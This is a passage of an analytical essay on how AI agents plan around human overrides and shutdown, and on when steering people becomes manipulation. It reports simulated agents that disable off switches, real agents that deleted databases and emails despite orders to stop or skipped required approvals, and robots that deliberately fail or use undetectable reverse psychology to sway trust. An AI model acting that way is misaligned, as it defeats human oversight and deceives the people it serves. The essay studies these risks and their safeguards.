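| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The first row compares deferring with switching off, and the other rows compare it with acting. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to an imperfect one. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

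A constant error rate is probably too pessimistic, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models this by setting the probability that the person allows the plan to $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. If $\beta$ is 10, the person wrongly stops the good plan 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12%. At these error rates, deferring in the first example is still worth 3.4.

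If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the person reverses the robot's best guess, and $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the chance of approval rises with the plan's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if those reversals were random. The first makes up for this, and is larger when the robot is less certain or the person is better at telling good plans from bad.

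Designers have reason not to make robots as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, robots earned the most when their uncertainty matched their evidence. Making them more uncertain than that strengthened their incentive to defer but lowered what they earned, and the loss was larger when they had more actions to choose from.

Overconfidence is the more serious danger because it can remove the robot's incentive to defer when the person could help most. Suppose the robot is 99% sure its plan is good and the person errs 3% of the time. The robot estimates the value of acting at 9.7 and of deferring at 9.6, so it acts. If such plans are good only 60% of the time, acting yields an average of −2, while deferring would have yielded 5.6.

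Later work on the game has also dropped the assumption that the person judges perfectly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate what they want. The paper proves that if the person is only partly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. However, uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee this.

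### Corrections that a robot misreads

Assistance games apply the same idea to longer tasks. The person and the machine share a goal that only the person knows, and the machine learns about it from what the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that even a person who makes no mistakes may be unable to correct a machine that misreads their actions.

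In one example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The person wants shape A, for which the only good next move is to place a block at the side. For shape B, placing a block on top would be just as good as placing one at the side. The robot initially assigns a 70% probability to the person wanting B.

The person places a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the robot's belief in A rises from 30% to $0.3/(0.3+0.35)$, or 46%. The robot still assigns B the higher probability, so it completes B. A block on top would have been worse, because it would have raised the robot's belief in B. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, no move by the person can stop it from building the wrong shape.

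The robot can solve this by assuming that people choose their moves partly to show what they want. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear with a block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step, whatever the robot believed before, in tasks where each goal can have its own distinguishing action. They cite a warning in earlier work that such a robot might be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about how people communicate, but reply that it would still respond more to people's actions than a robot that takes every move literally.

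*AssistanceZero* shows that a machine can learn from corrections in a much larger task, building houses in the video game Minecraft. When the assistant built some walls too high, the player broke one block, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks. In simulations, a model of a human player completed 71% of a house with 200 block actions alone, and 80% with 158 actions with the assistant's help. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant. The players only corrected how the assistant built, so the study doesn't show how it would respond to a shutdown command.

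### Rewarding the machine for interventions

Researchers who favour planning around interventions can reply that the centaur model allows the designer to give the machine a bonus for each override.

The car that avoided the supervised main road shows how hard it is to choose the bonus. If the bonus for a stopped trip is less than 4, the car still earns more on the back road. Between 4 and 10, it takes the main road but would earn more if the supervisor left it alone. At exactly 10, a stopped trip earns as much as a completed one, so the car has no incentive to avoid being stopped. Above 10, it earns more when stopped, so it has an incentive to drive in a way that alarms the supervisor.

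The right bonus also differs from trip to trip. A bonus of 10 is far too high if completing the trip would earn only 3. To set it correctly every time, the designer has to know what the machine would have earned without the intervention. Even then, the machine is only indifferent, with no reason to resist an intervention and no reason to keep the off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe earlier work by Soares and colleagues with a similar limit. So this reply works for a machine that does one well-understood task, such as an autopilot that tests its pilot's attention, but is much less convincing for a general assistant.

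### What a machine loses by ignoring interventions

Another reply is that a machine that ignores interventions can cause harm and also wastes effort. For example, if the supervisor stops every trip on the main road, the Q-learning car earns 0 each time, when it could have earned 7 on the back road.

A person can cause harm by interrupting something that is dangerous to leave half-finished. Suppose a car gets a reward of 10 for completing an overtake of a truck and 0 for staying behind it, but a nervous passenger brakes halfway through 20% of overtakes, which gives a reward of −50. Overtaking then has an average reward of −2, but a car that doesn't plan for the braking overtakes anyway. Giving the car a bonus when the passenger brakes doesn't help, because a bonus that made up for the whole loss would leave the car as willing to overtake as if nobody ever braked.

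Langlois and Everitt found a similar problem in two small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor might interrupt the agent unless it disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, which would make many of its later moves random. Q-learning left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, because it ignored this effect. An evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Each algorithm either accounted for both the interruptions and the whisky's effect or ignored both.

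The designer can sometimes make the agent account for its drunken stumbling and still ignore the supervisor. If Q-learning records the move the agent chose, instead of the one that happened, the stumbling counts as part of the environment and the agent learns to avoid whisky. This works only when the change to the agent's move depends on what it is choosing at that moment, and not on the rest of its policy.

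The objection therefore applies to machines that ignore everything that interferes with their actions, but not to machines that ignore only shutdown commands. The overtaking car is a harder case, because the intervention itself is the dangerous event. A car that allows for the passenger's braking will stay behind the truck, as the passenger would want. But it also has a reason to favour anything else that makes the passenger less likely to brake.

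### Microsoft's shutdown rule

Another option is to require machines to accept shutdown, whatever their plans would recommend. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the draft would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to train its models on the code afterwards. The draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

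A rule against planning around interventions is stricter than the off-switch game, which allows a confident robot to bypass a person who makes mistakes. In one example, the robot is 99% sure its plan is good and the person errs 3% of the time. If the robot's confidence is justified, staying open to shutdown loses an average of 0.1 points. If its plans are good only 60% of the time, staying open gains an average of 7.6 points. With these numbers, the rule is worthwhile if the robot is that overconfident in more than about 1.3% of cases.

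A written rule doesn't determine how a model trained on it will behave. Adding a penalty for resisting shutdown and then maximizing reward removes the incentive to resist only where the penalty applies. Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy behaved well in the supervisor's test but still exploited the flaw in its reward.

### Agents that people couldn't stop

A machine that accepts every shutdown command is safe only if someone has time to give one. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. They classed 242 as high-autonomy, meaning that the AI took the lead, and 453 as low-autonomy, with a person involved at each step. An incident could involve several kinds of failure, including these:

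| What went wrong | All incidents | High autonomy | Low autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| An attempt to stop the AI or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 | 25 |

One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, leaving no time to intervene. Another agent began deleting a user's emails in bulk and continued after she repeatedly told it to stop. By the time she got to her computer to shut it down, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200. Some of the low-autonomy failures occurred in conversations, as when the companion chatbot Replika kept making sexual advances after users had rejected them.

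The counts can't show how common these failures are, because they cover only incidents that became public. They also don't show whether any of the agents had learned to avoid interventions. Wang and colleagues coded what the reports described and did not try to infer motives.

They blame how companies deploy agents more than the models themselves. They think the most important factors are how much an agent does between one point of human involvement and the next, and whether people can undo it. They also warn that an agent may treat a prohibition in a prompt as one more instruction to weigh against the others. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a production database even though its user had told it to make no changes. A rule outside the prompt can also fail if the agent has permission to bypass it. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its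 Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, skipped the approval and took a service offline for about 13 hours.

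## How accurate the machine's model of the person must be

A machine has to predict a person's overrides if it is to plan around them, but it can't learn from an override without knowing why the person stepped in. A car can check its predictions against what its passenger does, but this may not reveal the passenger's reason, because several reasons may fit the same behaviour equally well.

### One override, two explanations

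Suppose a car proposes the motorway, and its passenger takes the wheel and turns off onto the coast road. The motorway saves time worth 10 points but has a 0.1% chance of an accident that would lose 1,000, so it is worth 9 on average. The coast road is slower, has almost no risk of an accident, and is worth 6. The passenger may have turned off because they enjoy the view, which is worth another 9 points to them. Or they may not care about the view but think the motorway's accident risk is 1%.

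| | Passenger who likes the view | Passenger who overestimates the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, as the passenger sees it | 9 | 0 |
| Coast road, as the passenger sees it | 15 | 6 |
| Motorway, in fact | 9 | 9 |
| Coast road, in fact | 15 | 6 |

Both passengers think they would lose 6 points by staying on the motorway. Under the override rule of Çelikok and colleagues, both take the wheel if the override cost is below 6, and neither does if it is above 6. The car therefore can't tell them apart, however often it proposes the motorway.

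Yet the car should respond to them in opposite ways. If the passenger likes the view, it should take the coast road next time. If they overestimate the risk, it should stay on the motorway, perhaps by moving into the far lane early so that turning off takes more effort than it seems worth. Keeping a passenger who likes the view on the motorway loses them 6 points, while taking the coast road with one who overestimates the risk loses them 3. The coast road is therefore the better choice if the probability that the passenger likes the view is more than a third, and the overrides don't change that probability.

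The car could learn more by offering a safe back road with no view, also worth 6. Only the passenger who overestimates the risk would leave the motorway for it. But this test works only because the car is considering just two explanations, and someone who takes the back road might simply like quiet roads.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even a machine that knew exactly what someone would do in every situation couldn't work out from that alone what they want, because for any reward function there is some planner that produces the same behaviour.

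The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They show that these three explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
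- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst action.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. These three contain that and very little else.

Even the true explanation of a person's behaviour has a rival that is almost as simple. The rival reverses the reward function and has the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, so the behaviour stays the same. If a passenger wants to arrive quickly and safely but is a little too worried about accidents, simplicity can't rule out that they want to arrive late and injured but act against those goals.

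These results assume a programming language in which operations like "reverse this" are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complicated than the three above. It would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

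People infer each other's goals all the time, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, which they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone. A machine that infers a person's goals from their behaviour needs such assumptions too.

The result matters less for a machine that only has to predict overrides, since all the explanations predict the same behaviour. Çelikok and colleagues' car doesn't have to infer the right goal because its designer supplies one, but this means the designer has already decided that a passenger who disagrees is making a mistake.

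### Assumptions from cognitive science, and questions

Cognitive science can supply some of the missing assumptions. Suppose the car uses research on how people judge rare events and estimates a 75% probability that the passenger has overestimated the risk. That leaves a 25% chance that the passenger likes the view, so the car should stay on the motorway. The maze study by Zhu and colleagues used a theory of forgetting, so the machine had to estimate only one number.

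Learning people's biases is much harder without a theory like this. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes how Shah and colleagues tried to learn these biases from people's behavior in several similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

The car could also ask the passenger why they turned off. If it considers the two explanations equally likely, always taking the coast road earns 10.5 on average, and knowing the real reason would raise this to 12. Acting on the passenger's answer beats always taking the coast road if the answer is right more than two-thirds of the time.

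An answer is also a kind of behaviour, so asking people helps only if the machine assumes that they usually mean what they say. That seems much safer than assuming a detailed theory of their biases, but it can still fail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions.

Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, survey systems that refine their model of a person using answers to questions, criticism of their suggestions, and requests for explanations. They also point out a gap in the surveyed systems that try to correct a person's beliefs about the task, all of which assume that the machine already knows those beliefs.

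### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the machine's conclusions. Hong and colleagues studied this for a machine that infers someone's reward function from their behaviour. They show that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model can make the machine badly wrong about the person's goals. They construct such a case for any task with continuous actions and any set of observations. The person in their construction behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but differs from it at precisely the actions the machine observed, which is unlikely in practice.

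Their second result is more encouraging. If $\theta^*$ is the vector of numbers that describes the person's true reward function and $\tilde\theta$ is the machine's estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the person's actual behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ is the machine's model of how someone with those goals would behave, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on goals. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the person chooses one of two actions 90% of the time. If the model predicts 80%, the typical error in the estimated reward is at most about 0.27. If it predicts 85%, the limit falls to about 0.15, so a more accurate model of the person guarantees a lower limit on the error.

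The formula requires that making an option more rewarding never makes people less likely to choose it. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this condition fails, but in their experiments with simulated and real people, small errors in the model of the person didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The formula also doesn't limit the damage from acting on a wrong reward, because a new situation can magnify the effect of a small error.

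The type of error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a robot that knew which bias a simulated person had with one that always assumed people were rational apart from occasional random mistakes. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a better one. The robot that assumes only random mistakes concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

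A machine can also be wrong about which options the person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper chooses a product in flashy packaging because they have no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. A car could make the same kind of mistake with overrides if it treated a sleeping passenger's silence as approval. The paper suggests that designers deliberately err towards the mistakes that do less harm.

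### Planning for a range of people

A machine that isn't sure which model of the person is right can choose a plan that works for several. The car at the two forks could commit to taking the fast road on 40% of trips, for an average of 9.4 points, or always take the quiet road for 9. With the 40% plan, the passenger takes the wheel if the car has overestimated the value they expect from the trip by more than 0.2. Always taking the quiet road gives up 0.4 points on average but tolerates an overestimate five times as large, up to 1.

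A machine that gives advice can handle uncertainty about a person's habits with the same worst-case planning that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use for uncertain adherence. It can efficiently find the advice with the best worst-case result across a given range of habits, provided that what the person does in one state doesn't restrict what they might do in another.

In the repair simulations, the loss from ignoring adherence depends on the person's habits. If the person repairs the machine only after it breaks down, ignoring adherence loses about 0.5% of the possible reward when adherence is at least 0.35, and up to 4% when it is lower. The loss is up to 13.3% if the person never repairs the machine.

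But preparing for the worst can mean different things. In the motorway example, a car that maximizes its worst result stays on the motorway, which is worth 9 for either passenger, because the coast road might be worth only 6. If the car instead minimizes the most it could lose by guessing wrong, it takes the coast road, where it risks losing 3 points rather than the 6 it risks on the motorway.

### How predictable people have been

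Three of the studies described earlier give some idea of how well machines can predict interventions:

| Study | Whom the machine had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur simulations, Çelikok and colleagues | Simulated people who always follow the override rule | Identified the person's model in about 10 of 100 steps |
| Table-clearing trust study, Chen and colleagues | Online participants watching videos of a robot | Log-likelihood of −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without |
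| Web-agent study, Guo and colleagues | People doing real web tasks | Step accuracy of 0.853, the same as never predicting an intervention; F1 score of 0.302 |

These figures measure different things, but prediction was easiest when the people were simulated. The web tasks were also more varied, and the models had few interventions to learn from.

How accurate the model must be depends on how much a wrong prediction would lose. The trust model fitted people's choices only slightly better than its rival, but planning with it still helped. If it had been wrong, moving the bottles first would have lost only about 0.1 points out of 8. A car at the forks that wrongly expects its passenger to accept the quiet road earns 2 instead of 9, so it needs a much more accurate model.

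### Language models as stand-ins for people

Developers often test AI agents on language models that play users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic these simulated users are. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks with a customer-service agent, then had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks.

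The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with one. The simulated customers gave more information at once than people did and were less likely to complain when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people.

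Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of realism into a score out of 100. The best model scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or behave more like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. In a small test, instructing a model to act more like the real participants lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6, because it made some behaviours more realistic but others less so.

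Newer models might do better, but among those tested, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic, except in OpenAI's GPT series. The human participants were also playing a role, so real customers may behave differently. The simulated users' lack of pushback is a particular concern for a machine that has to predict overrides, because if it learned from them, it would probably expect too little resistance from real users.

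A simulator may also imitate some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Using a different language model to simulate the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Learning about each user separately would help, but people who rarely intervene give the machine little to learn from.

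### People who adapt to the machine

Even an accurate model can go out of date once the machine starts acting on it. In the earlier advice example, a machine that measures an adherence level of 0.6 should advise people to go on, which earns 5.2 on average instead of 4. But 24% of them will go on and then ignore the second piece of advice, which leaves them with nothing. If enough of them blame the machine for this and adherence falls to 0.3, the same advice earns 3.7, and people would be better off without it.

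People change in response to machines. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on, so a model fitted to the early requests would later predict more than three times as many refusals as occurred. People can also become less cooperative, as when drivers stop letting in a self-driving car that always gives way.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expect adherence to change as people see more of a machine's advice. They doubt that a machine could plan for every such change in a long task, and suggest that it keep re-estimating adherence instead. Existing methods can handle a quantity that drifts slowly or one that occasionally jumps, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet haven't tested either kind of method on this problem.

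Re-estimating is harder for a machine that has learned to avoid overrides, because it no longer sees any. A car that always takes the detour around the doughnut shop gets no evidence that its passenger has stopped craving doughnuts. It could test the short road occasionally. With the values used earlier (10 for the short road, 8 for the detour and 2 for a doughnut), a test loses 6 points if the passenger is still tempted, and gains 2 points on that trip and every later one if they aren't. With 20 trips left, the test is worthwhile if the chance that the passenger has changed is more than about 13%. With two trips left, the chance has to be more than 60%.

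## When steering a person is help and when it is manipulation

A machine that can predict when a person will override it can choose actions the person will allow. This is steering, which means selecting actions or advice partly for their effect on what the person will do. The car that avoids the doughnut shop steers its passenger, and so does the robot that drops bottles to lose someone's trust. Most people would probably welcome the car's steering and resent the robot's, although both machines plan in much the same way.

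### The case for steering

Çelikok and colleagues say their machine nudges people towards better decisions. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably affects what people choose, without forbidding any option or changing their incentives much. They defend nudges that leave people better off "as judged by themselves".

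The detour largely fits this description. The passenger asked the car to help them eat healthily and named the destination, and they can take the wheel at any time. If they stop for a doughnut, they regret it, so the car acts on a judgement they would later make themselves. The car also can't avoid influencing them, because it has to take some road, and the short one would tempt them to stop.

However, the car does more than a typical nudge. A shop that moves its doughnuts to a lower shelf still leaves them within reach, while the car takes the passenger farther away from them. Getting a doughnut takes more effort as the detour gets longer.

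### The case against steering

The passenger asked for a ride to a restaurant, not for the car to work out how much disagreement they will put up with and stay just below that level. People who don't know that a machine is using their reactions can't object or change how they behave.

The machine may also be the one that is wrong. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, a machine with the wrong values still gets the person to accept its choice, and the team loses points. Successful steering prevents the override that might have alerted someone to the mistake.

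The method works equally well for a bad goal. If a doughnut chain paid for each visit, the car would use the same planning to find a route past the shop that the passenger wouldn't bother to reject. The right to override protects passengers less than it seems to, because an optimistic passenger may accept a trip one step at a time that they would have refused as a whole, as at the two forks.

### Advice made worse on purpose

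Some good advice is hard to believe. In *When Suboptimal Rules*, Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015) tested whether people do better with advice that is slightly wrong but easier to accept. They recruited 300 people online to play one of two games. In each game, 50 people got no advice, 50 got the best advice, and 50 got advice shifted towards what people find intuitive.

In the first game, the player offers to buy a company. Its value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the seller knows it. The company is worth $x$ times as much to the player, who knows $x$. The seller accepts any offer above what the company is worth to them.

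If $x$ is 1.8 and the player offers 60, the seller accepts only if the company is worth less than 60 to the seller. The companies sold at that price are worth 30 on average to the seller and 1.8 times that, or 54, to the player, who therefore loses 6 on average. Any positive offer loses money on average when $x$ is below 2, so the best offer is 0. When $x$ is above 2, the best offer is 100. Without advice, players made the best offer only 3% of the time.

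When $x$ was 1.8, the altered advice was to offer about 26. That offer loses 0.7 points on average, counting the times the seller rejects it, while an offer of 60 loses 3.6. Suppose that everyone who rejects the advice offers 60. If 35% of people would accept the advice to offer nothing, the altered advice leads to a smaller average loss as long as more than 43% accept it.

| Offers within 10 points of the best | With the best advice | With the altered advice |
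|---|---|---|
| $x$ below 2 | 35% | 40% |
| $x$ above 2 | 43% | 64% |

Average expected profit was also higher with the altered advice. In the second game, participants estimated the chance that two students in a class share a birthday, which is 86.4% for a class of 38. When the adviser gave them the correct figure, 28% to 38% of participants, depending on class size, were still off by more than 20 percentage points. With the altered figure, 16% to 32% were.

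These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The significance tests compared all three groups at once, so they don't show that altered advice beat the best advice. For most values of $x$, the altered advice was within 10 points of the best offer, so people who simply followed it count as successes in the table.

Altered advice also helps some people but leaves others worse off. Between 22% and 42% of participants adopted the correct birthday figure when the adviser gave it to them, but very few of those given altered advice got it exactly right. Elmalech and colleagues suggest building an adviser that could avoid this by predicting who would believe the truth.

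When $x$ was 1 or 3, both advisers recommended the same offer, but people followed it more often when it came from the adviser that altered its other recommendations. Elmalech and colleagues think these people had come to trust their adviser more. If so, that trust came partly from advice that was worse by the machine's own calculations.

It's unclear how long such trust would last. In *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction*, Levy and Sarne (2016) doubt that methods designed for one-off advice work well when people use an adviser repeatedly. They tested two methods of altering advice for repeated use in experiments with hundreds of people. One was meant to increase profit and the other to increase satisfaction with the adviser. Each did so without doing worse on the other measure.

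### Would it still work if the person knew?

Definitions of manipulation vary, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) finds that they depend on four things: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The detour, the dropped bottles and the altered advice all come from a machine with an incentive to influence someone. They differ most in how much they depend on secrecy.

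The car could announce at the start that it was taking a detour to avoid the doughnut shop, and a passenger who wanted the vegan meal would probably agree. Steering of this kind is help, as long as the car tells the passenger. Moving into the far lane to make turning off more difficult would be harder to defend, because that works by making it harder for the passenger to disagree.

When a robot drops bottles on purpose, the tactic works only if the person thinks the drops were accidental. They correctly conclude that they shouldn't let the robot take the glass, but they base this on false evidence. Deliberate failure is therefore manipulation even when it protects the person, and the only plausible excuse is that the robot has no honest way to warn them.

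Altered advice could be help or manipulation. A doctor can recommend a medium dose because the patient won't accept a high one, and can explain this. The company adviser could say that the best offer is 0, but that anyone who can't accept this should offer no more than 26. Elmalech and colleagues didn't test such wording, and they don't mention telling participants that the advice was altered. The birthday advice is harder to excuse, because participants wanted a fact and the machine gave them a deliberately false number.

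### Robots that learn reverse psychology

A machine can manipulate people without anyone programming it to. In the simulations of *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, a robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises its human partner whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. The partner usually follows the advice when their trust is high and does the opposite when it is low. The robot takes this into account when it plans how to minimize injuries and delays.

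Someone who reliably does the opposite of what a robot recommends is as easy to control as someone who reliably obeys. If the person's trust is low, the robot recommends the opposite of the action its plan calls for. If trust is in the middle, the robot may give bad advice to lower it further, because a failure changes trust twice as much as a success.

The proposed remedy is a bonus whenever the robot's recommendation matches what the pair finds at the site, which also raises trust. In these results, the robot's scans are accurate and trust runs from 0 to 1:

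| Starting trust | Robot's objective | Average loss from injuries and delays | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Task only | 798 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | Task and trust bonus | 801 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Task only | 768 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 | Task and trust bonus | 833 | 0.35 |

The person and the task-only robot did better together when trust started low than when it started high. Adding the bonus barely raises losses if the person already trusts the robot, but raises them by about 8% if they don't. The bonus also shrinks from about 30 points at the first site to less than 0.05 at the last, where the robot still manipulates a distrustful partner.

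No one knows how often real people do the opposite of what a robot advises. If distrustful partners ignore the advice and use their own judgement, the task-only robot that expects reverse psychology loses 809 points, while one that expects to be ignored loses 711. So a robot that wrongly expects people to do the opposite can manipulate them and make them worse off.

Rewarding trust can also teach a robot to deceive people only when they won't find out. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulated the card game Cheat, in which players may lie about the cards they put down. The robot can see whether an opponent is lying and advises a teammate on whether to challenge. The teammate can tell whether the advice was good only if there is a challenge, because that reveals the cards.

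| Robot's objective | Reverse psychology that led to a challenge | Reverse psychology that prevented one |
|---|---|---|
| Winning only | 3,484 times | 454 times |
| Winning, plus trust when trust is low | 192 times | 1,468 times |

Yu and colleagues regard the second robot as a good balance between trust and performance, but it used undetectable reverse psychology more than three times as often as the first. The reward measured the teammate's trust but not the robot's honesty. When trust was low, the second robot's teammate made the right call 42% of the time, compared with 53% when the robot gave random advice.

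### Whose judgement counts

Thaler and Sunstein's standard, that people should be better off by their own judgement, is ambiguous when that judgement changes. The car's passenger wants the vegan meal when setting out, wants the doughnut when outside the shop, and regrets it afterwards.

The car follows the preference the passenger has when setting out and when looking back, not the one they have outside the shop. That seems right for doughnuts, but the model doesn't justify it. Çelikok and colleagues define the best route using exponential discounting, so they assume from the start that being close to the doughnut shouldn't change the passenger's preference. They also acknowledge that even a machine's designer usually doesn't know the true objective.

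A person's later approval isn't enough to justify steering them, because the steering can produce that approval. A self-driving car could stop for doughnuts every day until its passenger no longer cared about healthy eating and was glad of the stops. If only the passenger's final judgement counted, this would be as good as helping them keep to a healthy diet.

The alternative is to let the earlier judgement decide. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs to be released, so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. A passenger with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped may urgently need the doughnut, and a car that relies only on their usual habits might wrongly treat this need as temptation.

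A reasonable compromise is for the machine to follow what the person decided when they were calm and knew how it would steer them, and to let them revise that decision later. They should still be able to override the machine in the moment, even if this means they sometimes give in to temptation. If someone has no settled view, the machine has no such decision to follow and much less justification for steering them.

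### Comparing the safeguards

**Disclosure** rules out methods that depend on secrecy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* distinguish persuasion, where people know about the attempt to influence them, from manipulation, which is usually covert. But a general notice that a car adapts to its passenger wouldn't tell the passenger much. The guidelines also acknowledge that people may be unable to resist an influence they know about.

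Consent lets the person choose the goal in advance, which partly settles whose judgement counts. But it covers only what was described to them. Someone who accepts help with their diet hasn't agreed to let a machine lower their trust in it or mislead them about the facts. Consent can also go out of date, so the machine has to ask again from time to time.

**Limits on which effects the machine may plan** don't require the person to notice anything. A designer could have the table-clearing robot evaluate its plans as if the person's trust would never change. Dropping a bottle on purpose would then only lose it points, but the robot would also have no reason to start with the bottles to earn trust honestly. A narrower rule would let it influence trust only by showing its real abilities and making true statements. That rule is harder to enforce, because someone has to check whether each failure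 is genuine and each statement is true.

**A guaranteed override** protects people from steering that has gone wrong if they notice and can act in time. Herrmann argues that people should be able to start, end and sometimes reverse an intervention quickly and easily. They also need to know why the machine is behaving the way it is, or they can't tell whether stepping in would help. But an override doesn't protect them from reverse psychology, because the machine's plan depends on the person rejecting its advice.

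Disclosure and consent are the best way to separate help from manipulation, and letting the person override the machine limits the damage when it is wrong. Restrictions on how the machine plans around the person matter most when the person can't realistically check what it is doing.

### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation, and Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. As of December 2026, the ban applies but the oversight requirements do not.

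Article 5(1)(a) bans placing an AI system on the market or using it if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect.
- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

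Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that harmfully distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

According to the European Commission, the first ban can cover techniques that a system learned without anyone intending it to. A company therefore couldn't defend a robot that learned reverse psychology just by saying that nobody programmed it to. A good purpose isn't a complete defence either. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous exercise.

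But the harm has to be significant. The detour, a dropped bottle and a poor offer in a game would almost certainly not qualify, even if the method were very deceptive. Altered medical advice might, if it seriously harmed patients. So the ban leaves most of the steering described here to designers and users.

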